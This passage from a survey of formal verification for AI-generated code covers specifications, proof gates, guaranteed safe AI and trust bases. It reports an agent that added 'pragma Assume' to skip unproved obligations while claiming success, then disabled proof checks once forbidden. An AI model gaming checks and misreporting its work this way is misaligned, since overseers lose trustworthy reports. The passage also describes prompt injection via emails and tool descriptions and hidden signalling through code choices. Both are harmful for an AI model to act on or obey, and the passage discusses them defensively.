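*Init* describes the starting states and *Next* the permitted steps. The brackets also allow steps in which none of the system's variables change, so that other components can act in the meantime. $F$ contains the fairness assumptions.

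Temporal logic distinguishes safety (something bad never happens) from liveness (something good eventually happens). "There are never two leaders" is a safety property. To prove it, one finds an invariant that rules out two leaders, then shows that it holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves it, just as each pass of a loop preserves a loop invariant.

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, $\textit{pending} \leadsto \textit{answered}$. A system that did nothing would satisfy every safety property that holds at the start, but it would leave a pending request unanswered. In the simplest case, the proof shows that every step either leaves a pending request pending or answers it, that the action "answer" does answer it, and that this action stays possible while the request is pending. Fairness then guarantees that the action eventually happens,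 so the request is answered. If requests wait in a queue, the proof also has to show that the number ahead of each one keeps falling.

Strelbytska and colleagues started from 16,459 pairs of a TLA+ specification and a property, and translated them into Verus in two ways. Their rule-based translator produced 5,160 usable problems, and agents proved 3,094 of them. Language models produced 12,352 usable translations, and agents proved 492 of the 500 they tried. The second success rate overstates the agents' ability, because those 500 came from problems already proved in the rule-based translation.

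Liveness was harder for the models than safety. Eleven models attempted 40 of the rule-based translations, ten of each type. They succeeded in 73 to 76 of 110 attempts in each of the three groups of safety properties, and in 58 of 110 in the liveness group. GPT-5.6 Terra solved ten out of ten on safety but only four out of ten on liveness, though the two sets of problems were about equally long. The strongest model, Opus 5, solved all 40, so liveness no longer seems to be a barrier for the best agents, at least on problems of this size.

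These proofs are about a design. They don't connect the TLA+ description to the program that runs, so the code can stop matching the description without breaking any proof. A refinement proof would connect the two by showing that every step of the code corresponds to a step that the description allows. Earlier projects such as IronFleet and Anvil did this for particular systems, and Strelbytska and colleagues leave it for future work.

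The safety properties of a cryptographic protocol have to hold against an attacker who can read, block and alter messages. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes a proof that, in the Signal messaging protocol, a stolen session key exposes neither past nor future messages. It also reports that formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, which secures web connections, found a way for an attacker to impersonate a client. Results like these depend on assumptions about the underlying cryptography, for example that nobody can decrypt a message without its key.

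### Noninterference, a property of two runs

Alice can learn something about Bob's company even if the application sends her only her own invoices. Suppose an agent writes a function that lists her invoices newest first if Bob's company has an unpaid bill, and oldest first otherwise. The function satisfies both halves of the contract, because every record belongs to Alice's tenant and none is missing, but the order reveals whether Bob's company owes money.

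Neither order is wrong by itself, so the fault is visible only if we compare two runs. Write $D \approx_t D'$ if two databases hold the same records for tenant $t$, whatever else they contain. Noninterference requires that

$$\forall u, q, D, D'.\;\; D \approx_{\text{tenant}(u)} D' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{answer}(u, q, D) = \text{answer}(u, q, D'),$$

where the answer now includes everything the user can observe, such as the order of the records, page counts and error messages. Let $D$ contain Bob's unpaid bill and let $D'$ be the same database without it. Alice's records are identical in both, but the function returns them in different orders, so it fails.

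An ordinary contract describes acceptable runs one at a time. If it determined the entire answer from Alice's own records, noninterference would follow. But most contracts leave some details unspecified, and code can use another tenant's data to choose them. Noninterference forbids this without requiring the author to think of every detail.

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, requires that the answer a program gives a user depend only on what that user may see. One can prove it with an ordinary verifier by placing two copies of the program side by side, assuming that they agree on everything the user may see, and proving that they give the same answer. Properties that compare several runs of a program are called hyperproperties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions them as an example of what a formal specification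 can express but typically cannot be expressed by a reward function, the numerical score used to train many AI systems.

In 2013, the seL4 team proved that their kernel, when suitably configured, prevents information from flowing between separated parts of a system. The proof doesn't cover what one part can infer from timing. Applications add a further difficulty because some of their leaks are intentional. For example, a sign-up form that rejects a taken user name reveals that another user has it. The specification has to list each such exception, and a careless one can permit far more leakage than intended.

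### Constant-time execution

Timing matters most in cryptography. Suppose a server compares a secret 16-byte token with a guess, one byte at a time, and stops at the first difference. An attacker who can measure the delay precisely enough can find the bytes one after another, in at most $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ guesses instead of up to $2^{128}$.

Programmers avoid this by writing code whose branches and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. If $p$ stands for the public inputs, $s$ and $s'$ for two possible secrets, and the trace for the sequence of branches taken and addresses used, the requirement is

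$$\forall p, s, s'.\;\; \text{trace}(p, s) = \text{trace}(p, s').$$

HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Firefox uses, gives secret numbers a special type so that code cannot branch on them or use them as array indices.

The logic for constant-time execution is no harder than for other kinds of noninterference, but the property depends on the compiler and processor as well as the source code. A compiler may turn branch-free source into machine code with a branch, and some processors take longer to divide large numbers than small ones.

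### Careless, compromised and hostile agents

An agent may be careless, compromised by instructions an attacker has planted in something it reads, or hostile, meaning that it works towards a goal the project would reject. The gate gives the same guarantee in all three cases, provided the checks on the proof hold. Gaps in the specification are more dangerous when the agent is compromised or hostile, because it can look for them, whereas a careless agent will hit them only by accident.

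A version of `list_invoices` can satisfy a contract about its return value by returning exactly the right records, and still send a copy of them to an outside server.

Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), gives an example that needs no malice. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires that neither file exist afterwards. The agent calls the deletion tool with the pattern `*.txt`, which removes every text file in the folder and satisfies the specification. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same, and Meijer adds one to the contract of the deletion tool to protect files that don't match the pattern. The specification of the task needs its own frame condition as well:

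$$\forall f \notin \{\texttt{foo.txt}, \texttt{bar.txt}\}.\;\; f \in \textit{after} \Leftrightarrow f \in \textit{before}.$$

Without it, `*.txt` would still pass, since the tool would be doing exactly what its contract promises.

No author will think of every such condition, so a project should also limit what the code can affect. In Dafny, a method can modify only the existing objects that its contract lists. An ordinary function in Lean or Rocq can't open a network connection. Outside the language, the operating system can block connections to all but a few addresses, and the database can give the application an account that can read invoices but not delete them. Either network restriction keeps the stolen copy on the machine, even though nobody wrote a specification that forbids sending it. However, a program with permission to send email can still send the wrong email, and only a specification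 of its behaviour can exclude that.

A hostile agent can also hide a message in its choice among correct programs. If 1,024 versions of a function would pass the gate, the choice can carry ten bits, perhaps to another agent that reads the repository. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests requiring a proof that a solution is the only correct one. The agent could then only supply that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Code almost never has a unique correct form, so a software project would have to use Ammann's weaker suggestion, which is to limit how much information the choice can carry.

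### Checking actions instead of code

A proof gate checks the code that an agent submits, but not what the agent does while it works. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Meijer, opens with a file that disappeared while Meijer was working with Claude Code, a loss that a check at the merge could not have prevented.

Meijer proposes that an agent should write its whole plan as a program and that a verifier should approve it before any of it runs. For example, a user might ask for a summary of recent emails, one of which contains hidden instructions to forward the summary to an outsider. An agent that reads the mail before deciding its next step may obey them. In Meijer's scheme, the agent writes the steps "fetch, summarise, return" before it has seen any mail, so the hidden text cannot add a step. An attacker might instead plant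 the instruction in the description of the email tool, which the agent reads while planning. The verifier would reject a plan that follows it, because the policy forbids data from fetched mail to flow into a message to an address outside the company.

If the right next step depends on the contents of an email, a plan written in advance has to cover each possibility, or the agent has to stop and submit a new plan. Meijer expects planning in code to improve agents' work but acknowledges that nobody has formally measured the effect.

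Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, applies the idea to business rules, using the case of a customer who persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for one dollar. The rules define a set of permitted deals and the agent's program defines a set of proposed ones. The verifier must show that the first set contains the second:

$$\forall c, m, p.\;\; \text{deal}(c, m, p) \Rightarrow p \ge \text{floor}(m),$$

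where $c$ is the customer, $m$ the model of car and $p$ the price. An SMT solver searches for a deal below the floor price, finds the one-dollar sale and blocks it. Meijer argues that society presumes people innocent because it is worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. With agents, he thinks the costs are the other way round, because a rejected plan is cheap to replace.

Other systems check each action when an agent proposes it. In Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026), Byron Cook, who founded the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services, discusses how to define and enforce what agents may do. One tool for this is Amazon's policy language Cedar, in which each policy permits or forbids a user or program to perform an action on a resource. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The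 language is simple enough for a solver to analyse a whole set of policies and determine, for example, whether a new version permits anything the old one did not. VeriGuard, a research system from 2025, uses a language model to write the checking code from a description of the user's safety requirements. It verifies that code before the agent starts, then runs it on every action the agent proposes.

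Checking a single action is usually easier than proving a property of code, because the values are known. Checking whether a record belongs to Alice's tenant, for example, takes one comparison. A proof has to cover every user and every database, but it then holds for all later runs without further checks. An action check works only if it intercepts every action. Action rules are also of little use for actions such as "run this script" or "merge this change", whose effects depend on what the code does. A sensible rule for merging would require a proof, so a project with capable agents has reason to use both methods.

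### Guarantees about the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach from software to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least gives a sound bound on the probability that it fails to.

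A proof gate is a modest instance of this scheme. One of the paper's examples is translating code from C to Rust, where the world model consists only of conditions on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Other examples include household robots that must never harm anyone and an AI system that diagnoses disease, whose world model would have to describe the human body.

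The paper's main argument for the approach is that tests can't establish safety against determined opponents. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways past its safeguards within a day of its release. This is a strong argument against relying on tests, but the alternative may still not be feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say it is difficult to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. They also warn that a measurable substitute for harm may stop reflecting real harm once a capable system optimises against it.

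Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann answers at length, objects mainly to the world model. Dickson argues that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody can yet describe the relevant parts of the world precisely enough for a proof to guarantee what will happen. Proving that a DNA-synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous would require predicting how an unknown virus affects a human body, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes of a single, specially simplified cell's life. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint about biology. He supports using AI to build verified software but denies that this can substitute for work on AI safety.

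Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, they reply, and the guarantee then weakens accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n .$$

A guarantee over many steps requires a very small error per step. With an error of one in a thousand per step, the formula gives a bound of only about 37% after a thousand steps. Raising that bound to 99.9% requires an error of about one in a million per step.

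They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is true, but approaches that promise less can rely on weaker assumptions. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. But their scheme needs a model that people can audit, and the system's ability to predict the world might exist only in a neural network that nobody can read.

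Ammann, a co-author of the paper, replies more convincingly that a model can be sound without being exact. We may be certain that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Ammann similarly proposes to check whether any protein that a virus makes could help it enter a human cell. This requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, just as a prover rejects some correct programs. But it covers only one way a sequence could do harm, and Ammann concedes that the full proposal is beyond current capabilities.

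In the discussion below Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes an approach that avoids the biology. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to be provably unable to make any others. This is an access-control property, and much of it is within reach of present methods. People still have to judge which sequences are harmful, because the proof ensures only that the machine can't make sequences outside the list. Someone also has to make sure that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

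Ammann thinks the "guaranteed safe" approach suits well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. Monitors would detect departures from the model and hand control to a simpler backup system. One critic in the discussion called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old.

The largest programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, has since moved towards software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple works, funds the programme, which originally concentrated on controlling physical systems. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director described a broader toolkit that would also cover software and hardware verification. By May 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was applying its tools to cybersecurity. ARIA attributes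 the change to the rapid progress of AI, but the change also moves the programme into a field that already has adequate models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, the toolkit is meant to let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work much faster and on a much larger scale than before.

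## Specifications that are wrong or incomplete

Suppose a project wants a function that sorts a list of integers, and its postcondition requires only that the output be in order:

$$\forall i, j.\;\; 0 \le i < j < \text{length}(out) \;\Rightarrow\; out[i] \le out[j].$$

If a sorting function's contract requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements that could be out of order. The prover will accept the function and the gate will commit it. Requiring the output to be as long as the input excludes the empty list, but a function that returns the right number of zeros still passes. If the output must also contain the same set of values as the input, $[1, 1, 2]$ can still come back as $[1, 2, 2]$, since a set doesn't record how often each value occurs.

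The usual fix is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same elements, each the same number of times. For integers, only one output then satisfies the contract, because its first element has to be the smallest in the input, its second the smallest of those left, and so on. But if the function sorts invoices by date, two invoices with the same date can appear in either order, and the project has to decide whether that matters.

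### Weak, contradictory and mistaken specifications

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions for part of this problem. Let $P$ be the precondition and $A(x)$ the set of outputs the postcondition allows for input $x$. A specification is strong if at least one input satisfies $P$ and $A(x)$ has exactly one element for every such input. It is weak if $A(x)$ has more than one element for some input that satisfies $P$.

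Some weak specifications are acceptable. For example, a contract for choosing a free port number can reasonably allow any free port. A specification is too weak only if it allows an output that the project would not accept, such as a sorting function returning an empty list for a non-empty input.

A specification can also contradict itself. No function that terminates can satisfy a contradictory postcondition, so the gate rejects every attempt and somebody will probably look into it. A contradictory precondition is more dangerous because every function satisfies the contract. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which a model had to translate a deliberately wrong mathematical step into Lean. The step was that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The model declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$,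 so the false step became provable. In a program, a verified caller would expose such a precondition, but unverified callers would not.

Finally, a specification can be strong and free of contradictions but describe the wrong behaviour. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a task that splits text into words. The specification's definition of whitespace covered four of the 29 characters that Python treats as whitespace. Tolmach and Klaus describe another case, in which researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of the Raft protocol as the database Etcd implements it. Claude essentially returned the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. No prover can detect this kind of mistake by itself, because it does not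 check the specification against what people intended.

### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge*, by Tobias Philipp, describes how agents at secunet, a German security company, built a collection of security software from published standards and descriptions in ordinary language. The agents wrote the contracts as well as the code and the proofs. The project began with GPT-5.5 and later switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. A human supervisor gave general direction, chose among the agents' proposals and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps.

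The agent began each module by writing tests and contracts. It then wrote the code and its loop invariants, ran the tests, and ran GNATprove. An instruction file described how to diagnose a failed proof and which repairs to try first, and the agent added what it had learned to the file after each project. Besides the proofs, known-answer tests compared outputs with published values, interoperability tests connected the software to independent programs such as OpenSSH, and timing tools checked for delays that depended on secrets.

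The collection has 77,700 lines of code. GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations, but what they guarantee varies a great deal:

| Software | Lines | Obligations | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Functional correctness for the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange. Absence of run-time errors for the rest, including all the post-quantum schemes |
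| IKEv2, for virtual private networks | 6,700 | 2,039 | Absence of run-time errors |
| TLS 1.3 and a client for Matrix, a chat system | 15,000 | 3,496 | Absence of run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Functional correctness for parsing, absence of run-time errors for code that handles signatures |
| SSH | 3,800 | 1,190 | Absence of run-time errors |
| Hash map | 1,800 | 5,039 | Functional correctness |

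People wrote the hash map and its contracts, so the agents' code comes to about 75,900 lines. The total number of obligations is a poor measure of assurance, because the hash map has almost three per line, whereas the TLS and Matrix software has about one for every four lines. None of the protocol software has a proof that it follows its protocol or that it is secure.

Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand, but the evidence is thin. Three modules, SSH and the post-quantum schemes ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. The ratio comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable implementation and proof, while the supervisor spent about six hours, a factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and the instruction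 file lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It involves only one developer, and the proof covers only run-time errors.

### Defects that survived the proofs

The agent's FrodoKEM code contained one of the defects that the proofs missed. The FrodoKEM encoder packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers, and the version of the scheme determines how many bits go into each number. The agent's code always packed two, which is correct only for the smallest version. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the known-answer tests for the smallest version passed, but the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

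Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. But the table above lists only the absence of run-time errors for FrodoKEM, so the more basic problem seems to be that no proved contract specified the encoding. A contract written by the same agent might have contained the same mistake.

The SSH software had a similar defect. After two computers agree on a shared secret $K$, they derive several keys from it. The standard, RFC 4253, requires each key to be

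$$\text{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, \textit{session id}),$$

where $\|$ joins strings of bytes, $H$ is a hash of the key exchange and $X$ is a letter that identifies the key. The agent's code put $X$ before $H$. This causes no run-time error, since either order gives a valid string of bytes. The opening handshake also appeared to work, because it depends on $H$ but not on the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH. If the agent had tested its software only against another copy of itself, both sides would have derived the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked.

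Human review caught a different problem in the first version of ML-KEM. When the agent could not prove some obligations, it added `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a fact without proof, and reported success. Philipp changed the instruction file to forbid this. The agent then marked many parts of the code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof. Instructions and human review were the only defence against either workaround, because some code, such as network socket handling, legitimately needs the exclusion.

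### Examples that a specification must accept or reject

The simplest way to test a specification is to try it on inputs and outputs for which the right verdict is known. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. If the number is absent, the answer is $-1$, and positions count from 0. They show four faulty specifications, each of which fails on one example:

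| Fault in the specification | Example that exposes it | Effect on a proof gate |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires a strictly increasing list | It excludes the valid list $[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]$ | Code that mishandles repeated numbers can pass |
| The precondition does not require a sorted list | It admits $[3, 2, 3]$ | A correct binary search cannot pass |
| The postcondition does not allow $-1$ | It rejects the correct answer for 24 in the list $[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]$ | Correct code cannot pass |
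| The postcondition allows any matching position | It accepts position 3 for 20 in that list, although the leftmost is 1 | Code that returns the wrong match can pass |

A gate lets bad code through when the precondition is too narrow or the postcondition is too loose. The opposite faults make it reject correct code, which wastes effort.

Agarwal and colleagues used this method to test how well agents write specifications. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Many of their test cases were inputs that competitors had submitted to break one another's programs. They extended Verus to run specifications on test cases as ordinary code. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models did so for 51.1% and 57.8%, and three models with downloadable weights did so for between 21.5% and 25.5%.

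GPT-5.3 Codex scored 58%, but it would have scored 77% without the cases that the specification must reject. The model usually understood the problem even when its specification was wrong. Python solutions from the same model were available for 187 of these problems, and 153 of those solutions were correct.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. Six models wrote Rocq specifications for the 164 small Python tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. For each task, the researchers had an average of 756 correct input-output pairs, plus ten incorrect pairs made by altering the reference program. A specification passed if a model could prove in Rocq that the specification accepted every correct pair and could not prove that it accepted any incorrect pair. Scores ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini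 3 Pro Preview.

These scores reflect the models' ability to write proofs as much as their ability to write specifications. Even with specifications that experts had written and reviewed, Gemini could prove for only 30.49% of the tasks that the specification accepted all the correct pairs. Many of the models' own specifications also failed to compile, including 22% of Gemini's and 92% of DeepSeek's. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Agarwal and colleagues run the specification, which separates its quality from the difficulty of the proof much better but works only for specifications that a computer can execute.

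Even a good set of test cases misses some faulty specifications. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made 943 small changes to contracts it had proved equivalent to a reference, then checked whether its test cases detected them. The tests detected 81.8% of the changes. Of the two kinds that are dangerous for a gate, they caught 391 of 394 narrowed preconditions but only 334 of 415 loosened postconditions. To catch a loosened postcondition, the test writer has to think of a wrong output that it would allow.

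### Altered programs

A prover can help find such outputs without anyone having to guess them. A tool can alter the program and check whether the prover still accepts it under the same contract. Silva and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically for Dafny. One example program computes how many rungs somebody must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. The tool replaced the function with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462.

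The altered program and the input form a certificate that the specification is weak. The input is needed to show that the two programs behave differently, because an alteration can leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Anyone can check the certificate by verifying both programs and running them on the input, without trusting the tool that found it.

To certify that a specification is strong, the tool asks Dafny to prove that the contract allows only one result. If $Q(x, y)$ means that output $y$ satisfies the postcondition for input $x$, the obligation is

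$$\forall x, y, y'.\;\; P(x) \wedge Q(x, y) \wedge Q(x, y') \;\Rightarrow\; y = y'.$$

The tool generates a small program that calls the function twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. Dafny checks this assertion using only the function's contract, so the proof succeeds only if the contract determines the result.

Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and it produced certificates for 91.3% of them. They completed four of the remaining 340 by hand, and a Claude agent did the other 336 for $90. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. The larger benchmark contains many specifications that its makers had already labelled weak, so the 85% that were weak were not all mistakes. In that benchmark's single-method files, however, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled "strong" were weak.

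In a sample of 431 weak specifications, the tool could expose about 69% just by replacing the function's body with default values, such as 0 or an empty list. A project could run this test on every new contract with little effort, and it would catch the sorting function at the start of this section.

Researchers have also found weak specifications in much larger systems by altering the programs. Silva and colleagues describe how earlier researchers disabled the IronFleet code that discards duplicate requests. The altered system still passed verification because its specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once.

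### Proofs that some input is allowed

A tool can check for a contradictory precondition by using the prover to try to derive "false" from it. If the proof succeeds, no input satisfies the precondition. If the proof fails, the precondition may still be contradictory, because the prover can fail to find a proof that exists. Producing an input and checking that it satisfies the precondition is more convincing evidence that the precondition is not contradictory.

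Checking contracts for impossible preconditions and for postconditions that are always true takes little effort but rarely finds anything. Wang and colleagues checked 7,081 contracts that models had written and Verus had accepted along with the code. They found 104 with these flaws, nearly all of which had an empty postcondition.

Preconditions that are merely too narrow pass the test. Zhai and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to specify and verify a loop that adds up numbers. In two of three versions of the experiment, the model proved a claim restricted to $N \le 0$, which left out every positive input. Their benchmark rejected these claims because it also had a list of inputs that the precondition must allow.

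### Comparison with an independent version

If a project has two specifications of the same function, written separately, it can ask the prover whether they are equivalent. Let $P_0$ and $Q_0$ be the precondition and postcondition of a trusted reference. The new contract is at least as demanding as the reference if

$$P_0 \Rightarrow P \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \Rightarrow Q_0 ,$$

so that it covers every input the reference covers and allows no output the reference forbids. If the reverse implications hold too, the contracts are equivalent. Unlike a set of examples, this comparison covers every input.

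Wang and colleagues made this comparison for contracts that five models had written for 762 tasks. Verus could prove equivalence for only 46.8% of the contracts it had accepted. Some of the others may also be equivalent, since a failed proof doesn't establish a difference, but many had real faults. In one task, the function had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract required the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection, so it would accept $[9]$ for the collection $\{[1, 2], [3]\}$. Models whose work Verus accepted more often did not reliably write better contracts, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that an agent writes good ones.

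The reference contract can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious reference contracts and judged 36 of them probably defective. After they added a missing guarantee to one, ten of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version. When a generated contract disagrees with its reference, somebody should therefore look at both.

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) compared theorems less exactly. It gave agents Python programs and asked for a complete Lean version of each, with an implementation, tests, theorems and proofs. The main results cover 176 Lean reference files. A language model rated, from 0 to 1, how closely the agent's theorems matched the reference theorems. Codex averaged 0.102 and Claude Code 0.098, although every file they produced compiled. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, 0.156, but on a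 different set of tasks.

These figures are ratings, not the share of theorems that were equivalent. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the model behind Claude Code in the experiment, and nobody proved equivalence in Lean. The researchers found only moderate agreement between a different judge and human raters. An agent that states useful theorems other than those in the reference may also receive a low rating. The results suggest that agents given only code often fail to state the properties an expert would choose, but they are a poor estimate of how often the agents' specifications are wrong.

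Interoperability tests use the same idea without a second formal specification. OpenSSH is based on other people's reading of RFC 4253, so a failed connection shows that the two readings differ. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the text, so that mistakes like the transposed fields would make proofs fail. He also suggests having several agents implement the same standard independently. Using several agents will help less if they run on similar models, because they may misread the same sentence in the same way.

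### Human review and the phrase "formally verified"

A person ultimately has to decide whether a specification matches the intention, and people make mistakes even on short examples. In the smaller of the two benchmarks that Silva and colleagues studied, 19 of the 185 specifications that people had judged to be strong were weak.

Language models can help find wrong specifications, but the results vary. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. Zhai and colleagues had better results when they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to audit 12 pairs of programs. All the programs had passed verification, but one in each pair had a planted defect. The model found all 12 defects and raised no false alarms. With only 12 pairs, though, the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%, and planted defects may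 be easier to find than natural ones.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that these difficulties make claims of formal verification hard to assess. Anyone can inspect and reproduce a reported bug, but a claim of verification covers all inputs, and a mistake in the definitions, the model of the program or the prover can invalidate it. Readers used to trust such claims partly because verification was so laborious that researchers staked their reputations on it, and other experts reviewed and built on the results. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead name the properties they have verified.

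There is good evidence that the phrase misleads. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs that formal verification had not prevented. Nine were in code that nobody had verified, so the phrase could have misled users even if every specification was right. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) also favours stating exactly what has been proved and against which specification. For Philipp's study, a customer would learn much less from "49,280 proved obligations" than from the table above.

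Kleppmann suggests that people stop reading the code and check the specification instead. He accepts that subtleties may get lost when AI translates between formal and ordinary language, but considers the risk manageable. He is right about sorting, because the two conditions fit on two lines and apply to every sorting algorithm, including ones that take hundreds of lines. The specification also stays the same when an agent rewrites the code. Keles's preference for evidence that people can inspect is partly compatible with formal methods, since a certificate of weakness is a program and an input that anyone can run.

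The reply fails when the specification is about as complicated as the program. A full description of a payroll system has to include every exception in the tax rules, and a reviewer may find it no easier to read than the code. *The Specification Spectrum* similarly notes that proving an entire AI-generated system correct first requires a flawless specification of everything the system should do. A short contract may also rely on long definitions that the reviewer has to check, as the word-splitting task relied on a definition of whitespace. Some requirements can't be formally specified at all. Philipp notes that no proof obligation expresses whether an interface is smooth or looks acceptable.

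Reviewing only the specification also fails when the specification is missing a requirement. The faulty contract for the shortest list lacks one condition that the correct contract has, and a reviewer has to notice that it is missing. Reading the code gives the reviewer another chance to find the mistake. A reviewer who read the SSH code could have compared the line that derives the keys with RFC 4253 and seen that two fields were in the wrong order. The specification that GNATprove checked had no requirement about their order.

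## What must be trusted beneath the proof

Even a correct contract describes a function in the prover's language, while the computer runs machine code that other programs produced from that function. The trust base is everything that must be right, without proof, for the theorem to hold of the running program. For the averaging function $r = a + (b - a)/2$ it has at least six layers:

| Layer | What the proof takes for granted | How the average could still be wrong |
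|---|---|---|
| Kernel or solver | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets it accept the version that overflows |
| Model of the language | The prover's rules match the real language | The model treats 32-bit integers as unbounded |
| Extraction and compilation | Each translation preserves behaviour | An optimiser rewrites the formula as $(a + b)/2$, which can overflow |
| Runtime and unproved libraries | They manage memory and do their other jobs correctly | The memory manager overwrites $a$ before the function reads it |
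| Operating system | It loads the right program and keeps others out of its memory | Another program changes $b$ |
| Hardware | The processor follows its manual | A faulty memory chip flips a bit |

With Lean or Rocq, the top layer of trusted software is mainly the kernel. With Dafny, Verus or SPARK, it is larger because it includes the whole SMT solver and the program that derives the proof obligations. These tools also usually produce no finished proof that a second program could recheck.

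Bergeron and Gorna (2026), in *From Rocq to Metal*, list the trust base of a real device. They wrote a demonstration application for a Ledger hardware wallet, a small device that signs payments, as one Rocq function:

$$\text{step} : \text{State} \times \text{Event} \to \text{State} \times \text{list of Effects}.$$

The function verified in Rocq takes events, such as data arriving over USB, and returns effects, such as showing a payment on the screen. One theorem establishes that the parser never drops or reorders the bytes of a payment. That guarantee relies on Rocq's kernel and on the extraction step that turns the function into Scheme, a small programming language. It also relies on the compiler from Scheme to bytecode, the virtual machine that runs the bytecode, the Rust compiler that builds the virtual machine, and the code that reads the buttons and draws on the screen. If the drawing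 code shows the wrong amount, the user may approve the wrong payment even though the theorem is true.

Operations such as hash functions run as ordinary Rust code, and the proofs rely on axioms that describe their behaviour. Someone has to keep these axioms consistent with the Rust code by hand. The design's main advantage is that the unproved part grows only when the device needs new hardware functions or built-in operations, however large the application becomes.

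### The bug in Lean's kernel

The kernel can accept an invalid proof, although it used to look like the safest of these layers. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug, meaning one that lets a prover accept a false statement, in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. Then, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The kernel accepted Kumar's proof, which contained no placeholders but exploited a bug.

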